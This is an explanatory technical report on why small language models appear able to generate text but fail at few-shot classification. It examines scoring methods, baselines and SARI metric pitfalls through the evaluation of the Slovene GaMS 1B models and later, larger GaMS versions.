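# Why small language models can generate text but fail at in-context classification, and how few-shot performance grows with model size

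## What do in-context classification and generation ask of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Few-shot prompting applies such a model to a particular task without further training. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, adds a new input, and lets the model continue the text. The method became prominent with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues tested on more than two dozen datasets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

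Smaller models have a more doubtful record. Vreš, Božič and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters*, built a family of Slovene models with about one billion parameters and prompted them this way. They concluded that the models could handle generation (writing a simpler version of a sentence) but not classification (picking the right label from a fixed set). This is surprising because picking one of two words seems easier than composing a sentence. Whether the difference is real depends partly on what each task requires and partly on how evaluators score a model's output.

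### From next-token prediction to a few-shot prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the network's numerical weights) to reduce the error. The resulting base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in ordinary writing. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the usual next step, instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good answers. This changes the weights and produces an instruction-tuned model.

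Model size usually means the number of parameters. "Small" here means up to about 3 billion parameters, and "sub-billion" means under 1 billion. The smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained alongside GPT-3 had 125 million.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. All the information the model gets about the task is in the prompt, as solved examples (demonstrations), an instruction, or both. A prompt with no demonstrations is called zero-shot, and one with k demonstrations is called k-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, while later studies often use three to eight. "Learning" may be too strong a word, since Brown and colleagues left open whether a model picks up a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it saw in training.

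Here is a four-shot prompt for sentiment classification. It has labelled texts and no instruction, a layout close to one used in *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025).

```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I left the cinema smiling.
Sentiment: positive

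Review: Two hours of my life I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I expected to be bored, and I was wrong.
Sentiment:
```

The generation task beside it is sentence simplification: rewriting a sentence in easier words while keeping its meaning.

```
Complex: The physician administered the medication at noon.
Simple: The doctor gave the medicine at noon.

Complex: Heavy precipitation caused the river to overflow.
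Simple: Heavy rain made the river flood.

Complex: She resides in a village adjacent to the coast.
Simple: She lives in a village near the coast.

Complex: The council rejected the proposal owing to its cost.
Simple: The council said no to the plan because it cost too much.

Complex: The museum will commence its renovation in March.
Simple:
```

The "Complex" and "Simple" markers come from *BLESS*, in which Kew, Chi and colleagues (2023) compared 44 models on simplification, using prompts with an instruction followed by three demonstrations. They found that this kind of template worked slightly better than demonstrations placed within running sentences, mainly because the outputs kept more of the original meaning.

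The first prompt has one right continuation, "positive", while the second has many, such as "The museum will start its repairs in March" and "Work on the museum begins in March".

### Choosing a label and writing a sentence

Write D for the four demonstrations, x for the new review and L for the set of permitted labels, here "positive" and "negative". In-context classification then follows the rule

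ŷ = argmax over y in L of P(y | D, x)

The answer is whichever of the permitted labels in L the model gives the highest probability as the continuation of the prompt.

Generation has no such list. The model produces one token, that token joins the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Under greedy decoding, the simplest method, each step takes the likeliest token in the whole vocabulary V:

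tⱼ = argmax over t in V of P(t | D, x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The loop runs until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The vocabulary size V is large, and Vreš and colleagues gave several of their models a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens. There are also alternatives to greedy decoding. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once (four in their case), and Kew and colleagues drew tokens at random from the likelier ones.

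Both rules use the same probabilities, but they can return different outputs for the same prompt. Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:" a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the token "I", 0.12 to "positive" and 0.08 to "negative". The classification rule returns "positive", which is correct. Greedy decoding returns "I" and continues from there, perhaps writing another review. An evaluator would record a success under the classification rule but an invalid prediction, meaning an output that isn't one of the permitted labels, under greedy decoding.

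### Three ways to read off an answer

Evaluators get a label from a model by parsing its free text, asking for a letter, or comparing the likelihoods it assigns to the candidate answers.

**Parsing free text.** The model generates text without constraints, and a script searches the output for a label. Vreš and colleagues used this method with greedy decoding. They computed accuracy on valid predictions only and reported the share of invalid ones separately, arguing that counting invalid outputs as wrong would hide the difference between failing to give a usable label and giving the wrong one. For example, if a model answers 100 reviews with 30 right labels, 20 wrong ones and 50 unusable strings, its accuracy is 60% by their method and 30% if every review counts.

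Parsing failures can also dominate a classification score. *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested models on sorting system logs by severity. With demonstrations, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0%, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 33%. Random guessing among the permitted labels would have scored above zero, but the 1B model produced long, rambling outputs with no clear answer, taking 39 seconds per log against 0.19 for the larger model. Its score therefore mostly reflects the form of its output and leaves open whether it could tell a severe log entry from a mild one. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) recommends that researchers report the rate of parsing failures beside every classification score.

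**Answer letters.** The prompt lists the options and the model must name one:

```
Review: I expected to be bored, and I was wrong.
A: positive
B: negative
Answer:
```

The evaluator usually compares the probabilities of "A" and "B", so it doesn't have to parse generated text. This multiple-choice format shows the model all the options at once, but the model also has to connect its choice to an arbitrary symbol. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluation, notes that this is not a natural task for a system trained purely to predict the next token. The order of the options can also affect the result.

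**Answer likelihood**, also known as the cloze format. Here the evaluator appends each candidate answer to the prompt in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(y | D, x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | D, x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The prediction is the option with the highest total, which is the argmax rule applied literally. This always yields a permitted label, even from a base model that would never have written one unprompted. The other options do not appear beside the question, so their order cannot affect the prediction.

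Likelihood scoring can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the question, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so short answers have an advantage. "Positive" and "negative" both have eight letters, but labels can differ greatly in length, such as "Human" and "Abbreviation" in a question-sorting task that *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) scores by likelihood. Common phrases also have an advantage, and a model may favour one label regardless of the review's content, a label bias that calibration tries to correct. Evaluators therefore often divide the total by the answer's length, or subtract log P(y), the answer's score without the question.

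For small base models, the likelihood format seems to be the most informative. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) followed 26 base models of 2 billion parameters through training to find which evaluation set-ups gave scores that rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. On Finnish and Norwegian tasks, the likelihood format did better in 76% of paired comparisons and answer letters in 20%. The gap narrowed to 61% against 38% for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, though this is a small sample. In one example, two set-ups that differed in answer format and several other choices ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

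Results are hard to compare across papers that use different scoring methods. Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3's classification tasks by likelihood, which rules out invalid predictions, while Vreš and colleagues parsed generated text, which allows them. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models have the same problem. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, scores base models by likelihood and instruction-tuned models by the text they generate, so a difference between the two groups may come from the models or the scoring method.

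### What counts as a good score

Most classification scores are accuracies, meaning the fraction of items labeled correctly. Guessing uniformly at random among C labels gives an expected accuracy of 1/C, or 0.50 for the sentiment task, even when some labels are more common than others. Always giving the most frequent label, known as the majority-class baseline, scores 1/C when the classes are balanced and more when they aren't. If 70% of the test reviews are positive, a program that labels every review "positive" gets 0.70. A model that scores 0.65 on the same reviews does better than chance but worse than this baseline. Macro-F1, which averages a separate F1 score for each label, gives the baseline only 0.41.

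Small test sets also make accuracy harder to interpret. On 100 two-way items, a random guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and researchers often try several prompts and report the best. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculated that the best of 10 random guessers on 100 such items has an average accuracy of 0.575. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, keeping the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of the results that beat ordinary chance, 22% did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers.

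Generated text needs a different yardstick because it has no single right answer. The usual one is overlap with reference texts that people have written. For simplification the standard metric is SARI, which compares the output with both the original sentence and the references:

SARI = (F1 for words added + F1 for words kept + precision for words deleted) / 3

F1 combines precision (how much of the model's output is correct) with recall (how much of the correct output the model produced). The full BLEU metric counts runs of one to four words and usually appears on a scale of 0 to 100.

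The museum sentence shows how partial credit arises. In this example, the only reference is "The museum will start its repairs in March", and the score is based on single words. An output that changes "commence" to "start" but leaves "renovation" in place has made one of two additions (F1 0.67), correctly kept six words and wrongly kept one (0.92), and deleted nothing that it should have kept (1.0). It scores 86. An output that copies the original unchanged earns nothing for additions or deletions, but it gets 0.86 for the words it kept and scores 29. In classification, a model that fails to do the task gets no partial credit on an individual item.

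The same is true of real test sets. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (Ryan, Naous and Xu, 2023) scored two programs with no linguistic ability on ASSET, an English test set with ten human simplifications per sentence. Copying the input got a SARI of 20.7, and cutting the last fifth of the words got 29.7. On BLEU, an older overlap metric from machine translation, copying scored 92.8 out of 100. On the same test set, Kew and colleagues report a SARI of 33.0 for OPT-1.3B, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 45.3 for human simplifications measured against one another. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 30 to 45, and OPT-1.3B is near the bottom. Someone who read 33 as a third of full marks and compared it with a classification accuracy at chance would overrate the model's generation.

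SARI is also a rough measure of quality. *ASSET* (2020) compared SARI scores with human ratings and found positive but low correlations, which were significant only for simplicity.

### Four separate demands in a labelling task

A model can give a wrong label, or none, for several reasons. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) lists the set of labels, the format and the input–label mapping among the things that demonstrations convey. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) add the ability to discriminate between inputs. Classifying the film review therefore requires four things of the model.

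- The answer must belong to the label set. "Neutral" is a sensible thing to write about some reviews, but it is not on offer.
- It must keep to the form. "She liked it" expresses the right verdict in words that a parser will probably miss.
- It must rest on a judgement of the input. "I expected to be bored, and I was wrong" contains two gloomy words and a favourable opinion.
- It must apply the mapping shown. If the four demonstrations had their labels reversed, the right answer would be "negative".

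In-context classification requires a model to judge the input, map that judgement to a label, know the label set, and answer in the right form. Which of these a test measures depends on how the answer is read. Parsing free text tests all four. Likelihood scoring supplies the label set and the form, so it tests only judgement and mapping. Answer letters also supply the label set, but the model must then match its answer to a letter. Simplification also has a required form (one sentence, then stop), but it has no closed label set, and its mapping is as loose as "say it more simply".

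Long and colleagues measured how much demonstrations help with label set, form and judgement by running four models on nine classification datasets, with and without five random demonstrations. They attributed each gain to an output moving into the label set, an output moving into a recognisable form, or a valid answer changing from wrong to right. Most of the improvement came from label set and form. Judgement improved little, and on every dataset it got worse for at least one model. All four models were instruction-tuned, and those whose size is public had at least 7 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for a base model with one billion.

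The mapping is harder to isolate, because in an ordinary sentiment prompt it matches what "positive" and "negative" already mean. A model can answer correctly while ignoring which label was paired with which review. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones, and performance dropped only marginally.

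## Where does the claim come from, and how strong is its evidence?

The claim that small models can generate text but not classify it comes from a single study, which tested models on seven classification tasks and one generation task. Vreš and colleagues mainly wanted to build a language model for Slovene, and they found the contrast when they tested it. Comparisons with simple baselines support the finding that the models failed at classification. The generation result is much less certain, because a program that returned every sentence unchanged might have scored about as well as their models.

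### Building and testing GaMS 1B

Slovene has too little text to train a competitive model from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while Vreš and colleagues estimate that existing Slovene corpora contain around 11 billion. They therefore continued pre-training OPT-1.3B, an English base model from Meta, on Slovene. They also included Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian, which are similar enough to help, and some English to preserve what OPT had already learned. The full mixture came to 28 billion tokens with their new Slovene vocabulary.

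GaMS (Generative Model for Slovene) 1B is a family of eleven variants. Three keep OPT's vocabulary and eight use the Slovene one. A new vocabulary needs new embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The team derived the starting embeddings for seven of those eight models from OPT's embeddings for related tokens, and set the eighth model's at random. All the variants are base models except OPT_GaMS INZ, which was trained further on about 7,000 questions and answers using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

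The team tested all eleven with few-shot prompts and greedy decoding. They drew new demonstrations at random from the training set for every test item. For the classification prompts, they used validation data to choose the number of demonstrations, which ranged from two to five. The simplification prompts had 0, 3, 5 or 10.

Six of the classification tasks belong to a Slovene version of SuperGLUE, an English benchmark for language understanding. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja produced this version using both human and machine translation (*Slovene SuperGLUE Benchmark*, 2022). BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, such as whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. In COPA, the model chooses the more likely of two causes or effects of an event. CB and RTE test whether a text supports a hypothesis, and WSC tests whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun. MultiRC has a harder format because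 the model must return the numbers of all the correct answers in a list. The seventh task, SI-NLI, is a separate Slovene dataset of sentence pairs with three labels: entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral.

### Classification scores close to guessing

The table covers every classification task except MultiRC, which uses a different metric. The GaMS accuracies are calculated from valid outputs only. CroSloEngual BERT is an older kind of model that processes text but does not generate it. Its scores were measured after fine-tuning, which is further training of the model's weights on labelled examples of each task.

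| Task | Test items | GaMS accuracy, lowest to highest | Always giving the commonest label | CroSloEngual BERT, fine-tuned | Invalid GaMS outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 30 | 0.47–0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0% |
| CB | 250 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0–2.4% |
| COPA | 500 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0–27.8% |
| RTE | 29 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0–3.5% |
| WSC | 146 | 0.42–0.55 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0% |
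| SI-NLI | 998 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 44.7–53.3% |

Testing eleven models on the five SuperGLUE tasks gives 55 accuracy scores. Only seven of these scores clearly beat the baselines that Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja calculated for always giving the most common label, and none does so by more than four percentage points. Outputs that weren't a permitted label were rare on most of these tasks, so they can't explain the weak results.

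The demonstrations may have supplied many of those labels directly. Vreš and colleagues noticed that the outputs tended to match the most common label among the demonstrations. They suspected that the demonstrations had taught the models the form of the answer and nothing about the task. A rough calculation for BoolQ fits this. With three demonstrations and two labels, one label is always in the majority. If the more common answer makes up 63% of the training set, as it does of the test set, a program that repeated the majority label without reading the question would score about 0.55, close to the eleven models' average of 0.57.

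The BoolQ and RTE test sets are too small to provide much evidence on their own. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja could afford human translation for only about 120,000 words, and they kept machine-translated items out of the test sets to avoid noise. This left 30 of BoolQ's 3,245 English test questions and 29 of RTE's 300. BoolQ scores range from 0.47 to 0.67, or from 14 right answers to 20, and a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.75.

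A score on only 30 questions can be misleading. The University of Ljubljana's *Model Card for GaMS-1B-Chat* reports that this later, instruction-tuned successor scored 0.80 on this 30-question version of BoolQ but 0.45 on a larger BoolQ set in another Slovene benchmark, where the standard error was below one percentage point. The two sets differ in translation and perhaps in prompting, but a reader who saw only the first score would think the model was good at this task.

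The stronger evidence comes from CB and SI-NLI. Both have enough items, and fine-tuned models do well on them, so the tasks are learnable. COPA and WSC are less informative because even CroSloEngual BERT does poorly on them. It scores 0.61 on WSC, which is lower than always guessing the most common label would score.

### What happens to the invalid outputs

On SI-NLI, every GaMS model gave an unusable answer to roughly half the items. The best in this respect was a variant called WECHSEL GaMS, with 44.7% invalid according to the results table, although the paper's text credits a sister model with that figure. Its accuracy on the remaining 55.3% was 0.33, which is what random guessing among three labels would give. If invalid outputs count as wrong, its accuracy is

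0.33 × 0.553 ≈ 0.18

Someone who wanted to use the model as a classifier would care about the 0.18. The 0.33 is harder to interpret because each model's accuracy is measured on a different half of the test set, and the items it gives valid answers to may be easier or harder than the rest.

The models do poorly whichever way the invalid outputs are counted. Even if every invalid output were counted as correct, WECHSEL GaMS would have scored 0.63, well below the 0.74 that SloBERTa, a fine-tuned Slovene model, got on all 998 items. The University of Ljubljana's model card also reports a separate SI-NLI result for the released GaMS-1B base model, whose accuracy was again 0.33. The precision and recall figures imply 433 entailment labels, 501 neutral and 64 contradiction, which cover all 998 items. If the model produced all of these labels itself, invalid outputs were not masking an ability to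 do the task.

The treatment of invalid outputs matters more on MultiRC. The base model, OPT_GaMS, gave invalid answers to 90% of the 333 items. It got about five of the remaining 33 exactly right, for a reported score of 0.15. OPT_GaMS INZ, the variant with LoRA training on questions and answers, had only 2% invalid outputs and a reported score of 0.07. The ranking reverses if invalid answers count as wrong, because the base model got about 1.5% of all 333 items right and the INZ variant about 7%.

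The INZ variant's roughly 7,000 question–answer pairs were enough to correct the form of its answers on MultiRC, but most of the answers were still wrong. The task is hard, and fine-tuned CroSloEngual BERT scored only 0.09. The improvement in form did not carry over to SI-NLI, where 53% of the INZ variant's answers were invalid, the highest rate of all.

Vreš and colleagues also list GPT-3.5-Turbo at 0.86 on SI-NLI and warn that the comparison is unfair because that model is much larger. But the University of Ljubljana's card lists the same score as "GPT-3.5-Turbo finetuned", so this model too was trained on the task. The study therefore has no SI-NLI result for a larger model given only a few demonstrations, and it can't show that size was the obstacle.

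### How much is a SARI score of 40 worth?

The generation results come from SENTA, a Slovene sentence-simplification task. Across all the prompts, the eleven models scored between 37.6 and 41.6 on SARI. Vreš and colleagues compared these scores with those in *SENTA* (Žagar, Klemen and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5-Turbo (38.76) and three models fine-tuned on 35,455 pairs of complex and simple sentences. The smallest of the three, a Slovene model with 60 million parameters called SloT5-small, scored 39.79, and the 750-million-parameter SloT5-large scored 41.01. A one-billion-parameter base model seemed to match both a far larger commercial model and models fine-tuned for the task.

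The full SARI metric marks additions, kept words and deletions separately for runs of one, two, three and four words and takes the average:

SARI = (1/12) × Σ over n = 1 to 4 of [F1 add(n) + F1 keep(n) + precision delete(n)]

An output identical to its input deletes nothing, so its precision for deletion is 0/0, and software has to assign it a value. The Hugging Face code that Vreš and colleagues cite for the metric sets it to 1. An unchanged sentence therefore gets the maximum deletion score, which makes its total score at least 33.3. In the earlier single-word example about the museum's renovation, copying the sentence scores 62 under this rule, compared with 29 when the empty deletion counts as 0.

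Most published scores for English use a different program. *EASSE* (2019), a package for evaluating simplification, computes F1 for deletion instead of precision alone. F1 includes recall, and a copy has deleted none of the words it should have, so it gets zero. This is why copying the input scores only 20.7 on ASSET. *GRS* (2022) breaks that score down into 0 for adding, 0 for deleting and 62.2 for keeping. Replacing the deletion mark with 100 gives

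(0 + 62.2 + 100) / 3 ≈ 54

This is approximate because the Hugging Face code also computes the marks for keeping slightly differently. Still, 54 is higher than the 44.9 that *MUSS* (2020) reports for human simplifications under EASSE's rule, so scores from the two programs are not interchangeable.

The English dataset closest to SENTA is Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for different reading levels. Žagar and colleagues made SENTA by translating Newsela with DeepL, keeping only the easiest versions and discarding sentence pairs that shared more than 70% of their words. On English Newsela, *MUSS* reports an EASSE score of 12.2 for unchanged input, which rises to about 46 if deletion gets full marks. SENTA's simple sentences probably have less in common with their originals, so copying should score somewhat lower there, but no lower than 33.3.

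If Vreš and colleagues ran the code they cite, an unchanged input on SENTA should therefore score between 33 and 46, and all of their results fall in that range. Under EASSE's rule the same results would be impressive, because copying would score about 12 and several trained English systems score between 37 and 43 on Newsela. The value of the generation result therefore depends heavily on this software setting. Scoring the unchanged SENTA sentences with the same code would be the simplest check, but neither Slovene paper reports that baseline.

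Models could reach 40 by merely copying or by making real but imperfect simplifications, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) describes a similar problem with systems that split long sentences but keep all the words. For these systems, three of SARI's five precision and recall scores are high from the start. The organisers of a biomedical simplification competition avoided the Hugging Face version of SARI. According to *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), its scores for some passages differ significantly from those of the original implementation, and only the original is known to agree with human judgements.

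The comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo has further problems. Vreš and colleagues copied its score from the earlier paper, which does not specify a SARI implementation, so the scores may have been computed with different code. The prompts also differed. Žagar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo three English demonstrations and asked for Slovene sentences of no more than ten words, suitable for people with cognitive impairments. The GaMS models received demonstrations from SENTA's training set. These match the style of SENTA's reference sentences, which gives the GaMS models an advantage because SARI is higher when outputs overlap with those references.

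Human judgements of SloT5-large, the best SENTA model, suggest that a model can score 41 and still produce many bad simplifications. With a linguist's help, Žagar and colleagues checked its output on 1,583 authentic Slovene sentences. They found 611 satisfactory simplifications and 561 problematic ones, and most of the remaining sentences were already simple enough. In one problematic case, the model kept the information that two passengers had called an ambulance but omitted that it was too late to help the victim. Nobody has published a similar check of GaMS 1B.

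### What the demonstrations added

The original claim is about in-context learning, so the scores without demonstrations matter. With only an instruction in the prompt, the eleven models scored between 38.5 and 40.3. Adding three demonstrations barely changed the average, and adding ten raised it by 1.3 points, from about 39.1 to 40.4. The models therefore achieved most of the score that supports "works well in generation" without any demonstrations.

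The average combines variants that behaved differently, though. The seven models with a Slovene vocabulary and embeddings derived from OPT all improved with ten demonstrations, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. For six of them, the confidence intervals at zero and ten demonstrations don't overlap. None of the other four models gained more than 0.3 points, and the INZ variant lost 1.4. Some of the models seem to have used the examples, but the gains are modest and became consistent only with ten demonstrations, while the classification prompts had at most five.

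Failed outputs were also scored differently in the two kinds of task. Vreš and colleagues report that the models sometimes answered a simplification prompt by repeating its instruction, "Poenostavi naslednji stavek" ("Simplify the following sentence"), which was the most common sentence in the prompt because it came before every example. This is the same sort of error as following the majority label. In classification, a repeated instruction would have been an invalid output, reported separately and left out of the accuracy, but the paper mentions no such exclusion for SENTA. SARI can even give these outputs some credit, because dropping the whole source sentence also drops the words that needed to be removed.

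All fifteen systems in the comparison, from a 60-million-parameter specialist to GPT-3.5-Turbo, fall within about four SARI points of one another. It seems more likely that the metric can't distinguish these systems than that the base models are remarkably good at simplification. Vreš and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their discussion of the results. They call the classification comparison inconclusive, which they attribute to the models' size and lack of instruction tuning. On generation, they write that "we need more tasks to get reliable conclusions".

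### From GaMS 1B to GaMS3

Vreš and colleagues expected instruction tuning to help with classification and left fine-tuning for later work. The University of Ljubljana's model card reports results for both. The team trained GaMS-1B on about 19,000 instructions with answers to produce GaMS-1B-Chat. On SI-NLI, the chat model scored 0.34, and its precision and recall imply that it labelled 978 of the 998 pairs as entailment. It averaged 0.457 on Slovene SuperGLUE, compared with 0.460 for the base model. Always giving the most common label would average about 0.52 on the same six tasks.

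Fine-tuning on the tasks worked much better, raising the chat model's scores to 0.71 on SI-NLI and 0.58 on SuperGLUE, close to those of the older BERT-type models. A network of this size can evidently learn these classifications, but GaMS-1B could not work them out from a handful of examples in a prompt, even after modest instruction tuning.

The card also includes one fairly controlled comparison across sizes. The team fine-tuned SlovenianGPT, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the same instruction data, and it scored 0.47 on SI-NLI, against 0.34 for GaMS-1B-Chat. The larger model was also based on Mistral 7B instead of OPT, so its size may not account for the whole gain. Its SuperGLUE average of 0.51 was still no better than always choosing the most common label.

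For the next generation, the team switched to Google's Gemma 2 and built versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. According to AlphaNeural's *GaMS 9B*, a copy of the developers' description, they also changed the test by using guided decoding, which prevents invalid predictions by restricting the output to permitted answers. Featherless' *GaMS 9B Instruct* lists a SuperGLUE average of 0.70 for the instruction-tuned 9B model, well above both the most-common-label baseline and fine-tuned CroSloEngual BERT. The 9B model's prompts contained no demonstrations, so the result shows that a larger GaMS model can classify from instructions but is little evidence of whether it can learn from examples. Because the base model, training data and decoding also changed, we can't attribute the improvement to size.

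By July 2026 the University of Ljubljana (2026) was offering GaMS to the public as a chatbot and a downloadable model. Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) introduced the 12-billion-parameter GaMS3-12B in March, and their paper, *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, is the most detailed account of the recent work. They trained Gemma 3 on about 140 billion more tokens, then on over 200,000 instruction and chat examples. GaMS3 answered 85% of Slovene BoolQ questions correctly with no demonstrations. The 1B base model had scored 38% on an earlier version of the same benchmark suite.

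GaMS3 may still have trouble with demonstrations. It matched or beat the original Gemma 3 12B on all seven benchmarks that the team ran zero-shot, but scored lower on the two that they ran with demonstrations. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it scored 0.69 against Gemma's 0.74 with five demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, where the model chooses between true and false answers, it scored 0.38 against 0.40 on one version and 0.54 against 0.58 on the other, with six demonstrations. The team suspect that the few-shot format caused the lower scores and suggest adding few-shot tasks to the instruction data. They did not report zero-shot results for these two benchmarks, so the content of the questions could be the cause instead. If their suspicion is right, the difficulty with demonstrations affects both generation and classification, because GSM8K requires a written solution and TruthfulQA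 requires a choice from a list.

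## Is generation really easier than classification for small models?

The GaMS results can't show that small models are better at generation, because copying the input might have earned a similar SARI score. In studies of other models, results differ on which kind of task is easier. Much of the difference seems to come from how many outputs count as correct and how closely each task resembles predicting ordinary text. Small models can write fluent sentences fairly easily, but when an answer has to be exactly right, they usually do better at picking it from a list than at writing it.

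### Why fluent text comes cheaply

To generate text, a model repeats the next-token prediction it was pre-trained to make. Classification uses the same prediction, but its score depends on the labels, which would contribute very little to the training loss, the error that training reduces.

A rough calculation shows how little the labels contribute to a model's training loss. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 165 million parameters on English text with a restricted vocabulary. The best had a perplexity of 20.6, meaning that on average it was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20.6 equally likely ones, which is a loss of 4.4 bits per token. The film-review prompt, with four labelled reviews and a fifth to classify, has about 90 tokens, so as training text it would give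 such a model a total loss of about 390 bits. Guessing the five sentiment labels at random would contribute one bit each, or five bits in total. A model could therefore miss the connection between reviews and labels entirely, and the labels would still make up little more than 1% of its loss.

Most tokens are also predictable from the words just before them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. They sampled positions in six kinds of document, from news articles to book chapters, and kept those where the model's top prediction was correct and clearly more probable than its second choice. Then they hid all but the last 32 tokens and gradually restored the rest until the prediction was right again. In 75–80% of cases, 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even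 when thousands were available.

This figure probably overstates the effect. It leaves out every token the models got wrong, and those tokens may depend most on distant text. Vakilian and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which required the short context to give nearly the same probabilities as the full text for all the likely tokens. Short contexts were still often enough, but less often than before, and some predictions needed almost the whole text.

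The whole film-review prompt fits into 96 tokens, so distance alone doesn't explain why classification is hard, either. The nearby word "Sentiment:" is enough to make "positive" and "negative" likely continuations, but choosing correctly between them depends on the meaning of the review.

The number of parameters a model needs to write fluently depends on how varied the text is. For *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Each story had to include a random noun, verb and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words, which kept the stories from being too alike. They trained small models on these stories alone, then gave each model the beginnings of about 50 new stories, sampled ten completions of each, and asked GPT-4 to score them out of ten. In the table, "consistency" means consistency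 with the story's beginning.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TinyStories | about 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| Trained on TinyStories | about 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Trained on TinyStories | about 8 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
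| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The model with 2.5 million parameters beat GPT-2 large, a model about 300 times its size, on all three scores. The comparison favours the specialised models, because every prompt was the kind of story they had trained on, and GPT-4 was grading imitations of text it had helped to write. Still, the order in which the abilities appeared is informative. The smallest model already had fair grammar, but its stories often had little to do with the beginnings it was given.

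Small models can learn to write stories like these even when the vocabulary isn't childlike. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) used Llama 3.1 to write one set of stories for small children and another for college-educated readers, with required words such as "verisimilitude" and "ephemeral". Models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters learned to write coherently from either set. N-gram diversity, the number of different short word sequences in the training text, predicted coherence better than simple vocabulary did. Templated stories repeat many of the same sequences, so a model has less to learn.

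In the same experiments, models of this size struggled when Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained them on ordinary web text, and the story models were coherent only on the type of story they were trained on. A few million parameters can be enough for one narrow kind of writing. A general model like GaMS 1B has far more parameters, but it also has to cover news, encyclopaedia articles and everything else in its training data.

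### Drift and repetition

A model can write grammatical sentences that don't fit the story it is continuing. In one of Eldan and Li's prompts, Alice and Jack meet a girl called Jane, who asks for their names. A model with 21 million parameters but only one layer continued with Jack saying "I'm Jane." A four-layer model with 33 million parameters had Alice answer "I'm Alice and this is Jack."

Eldan and Li found that the number of layers mattered more for keeping track of context, while network width mattered more for knowing facts. Their one-layer model got some facts right but failed every test of context-tracking. A network could write fluently and still fail at few-shot classification, which also depends on using information from earlier in the prompt.

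Small models also tend to repeat themselves. How often they do so depends on the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the output is. If z is the model's score for a token t, then

P(t) ∝ exp(z / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and as it approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of base models, produced coherent text only in a narrow band of temperatures. Their output was repetitive at lower temperatures and incoherent at higher ones, and for some prompts no temperature produced coherent text.

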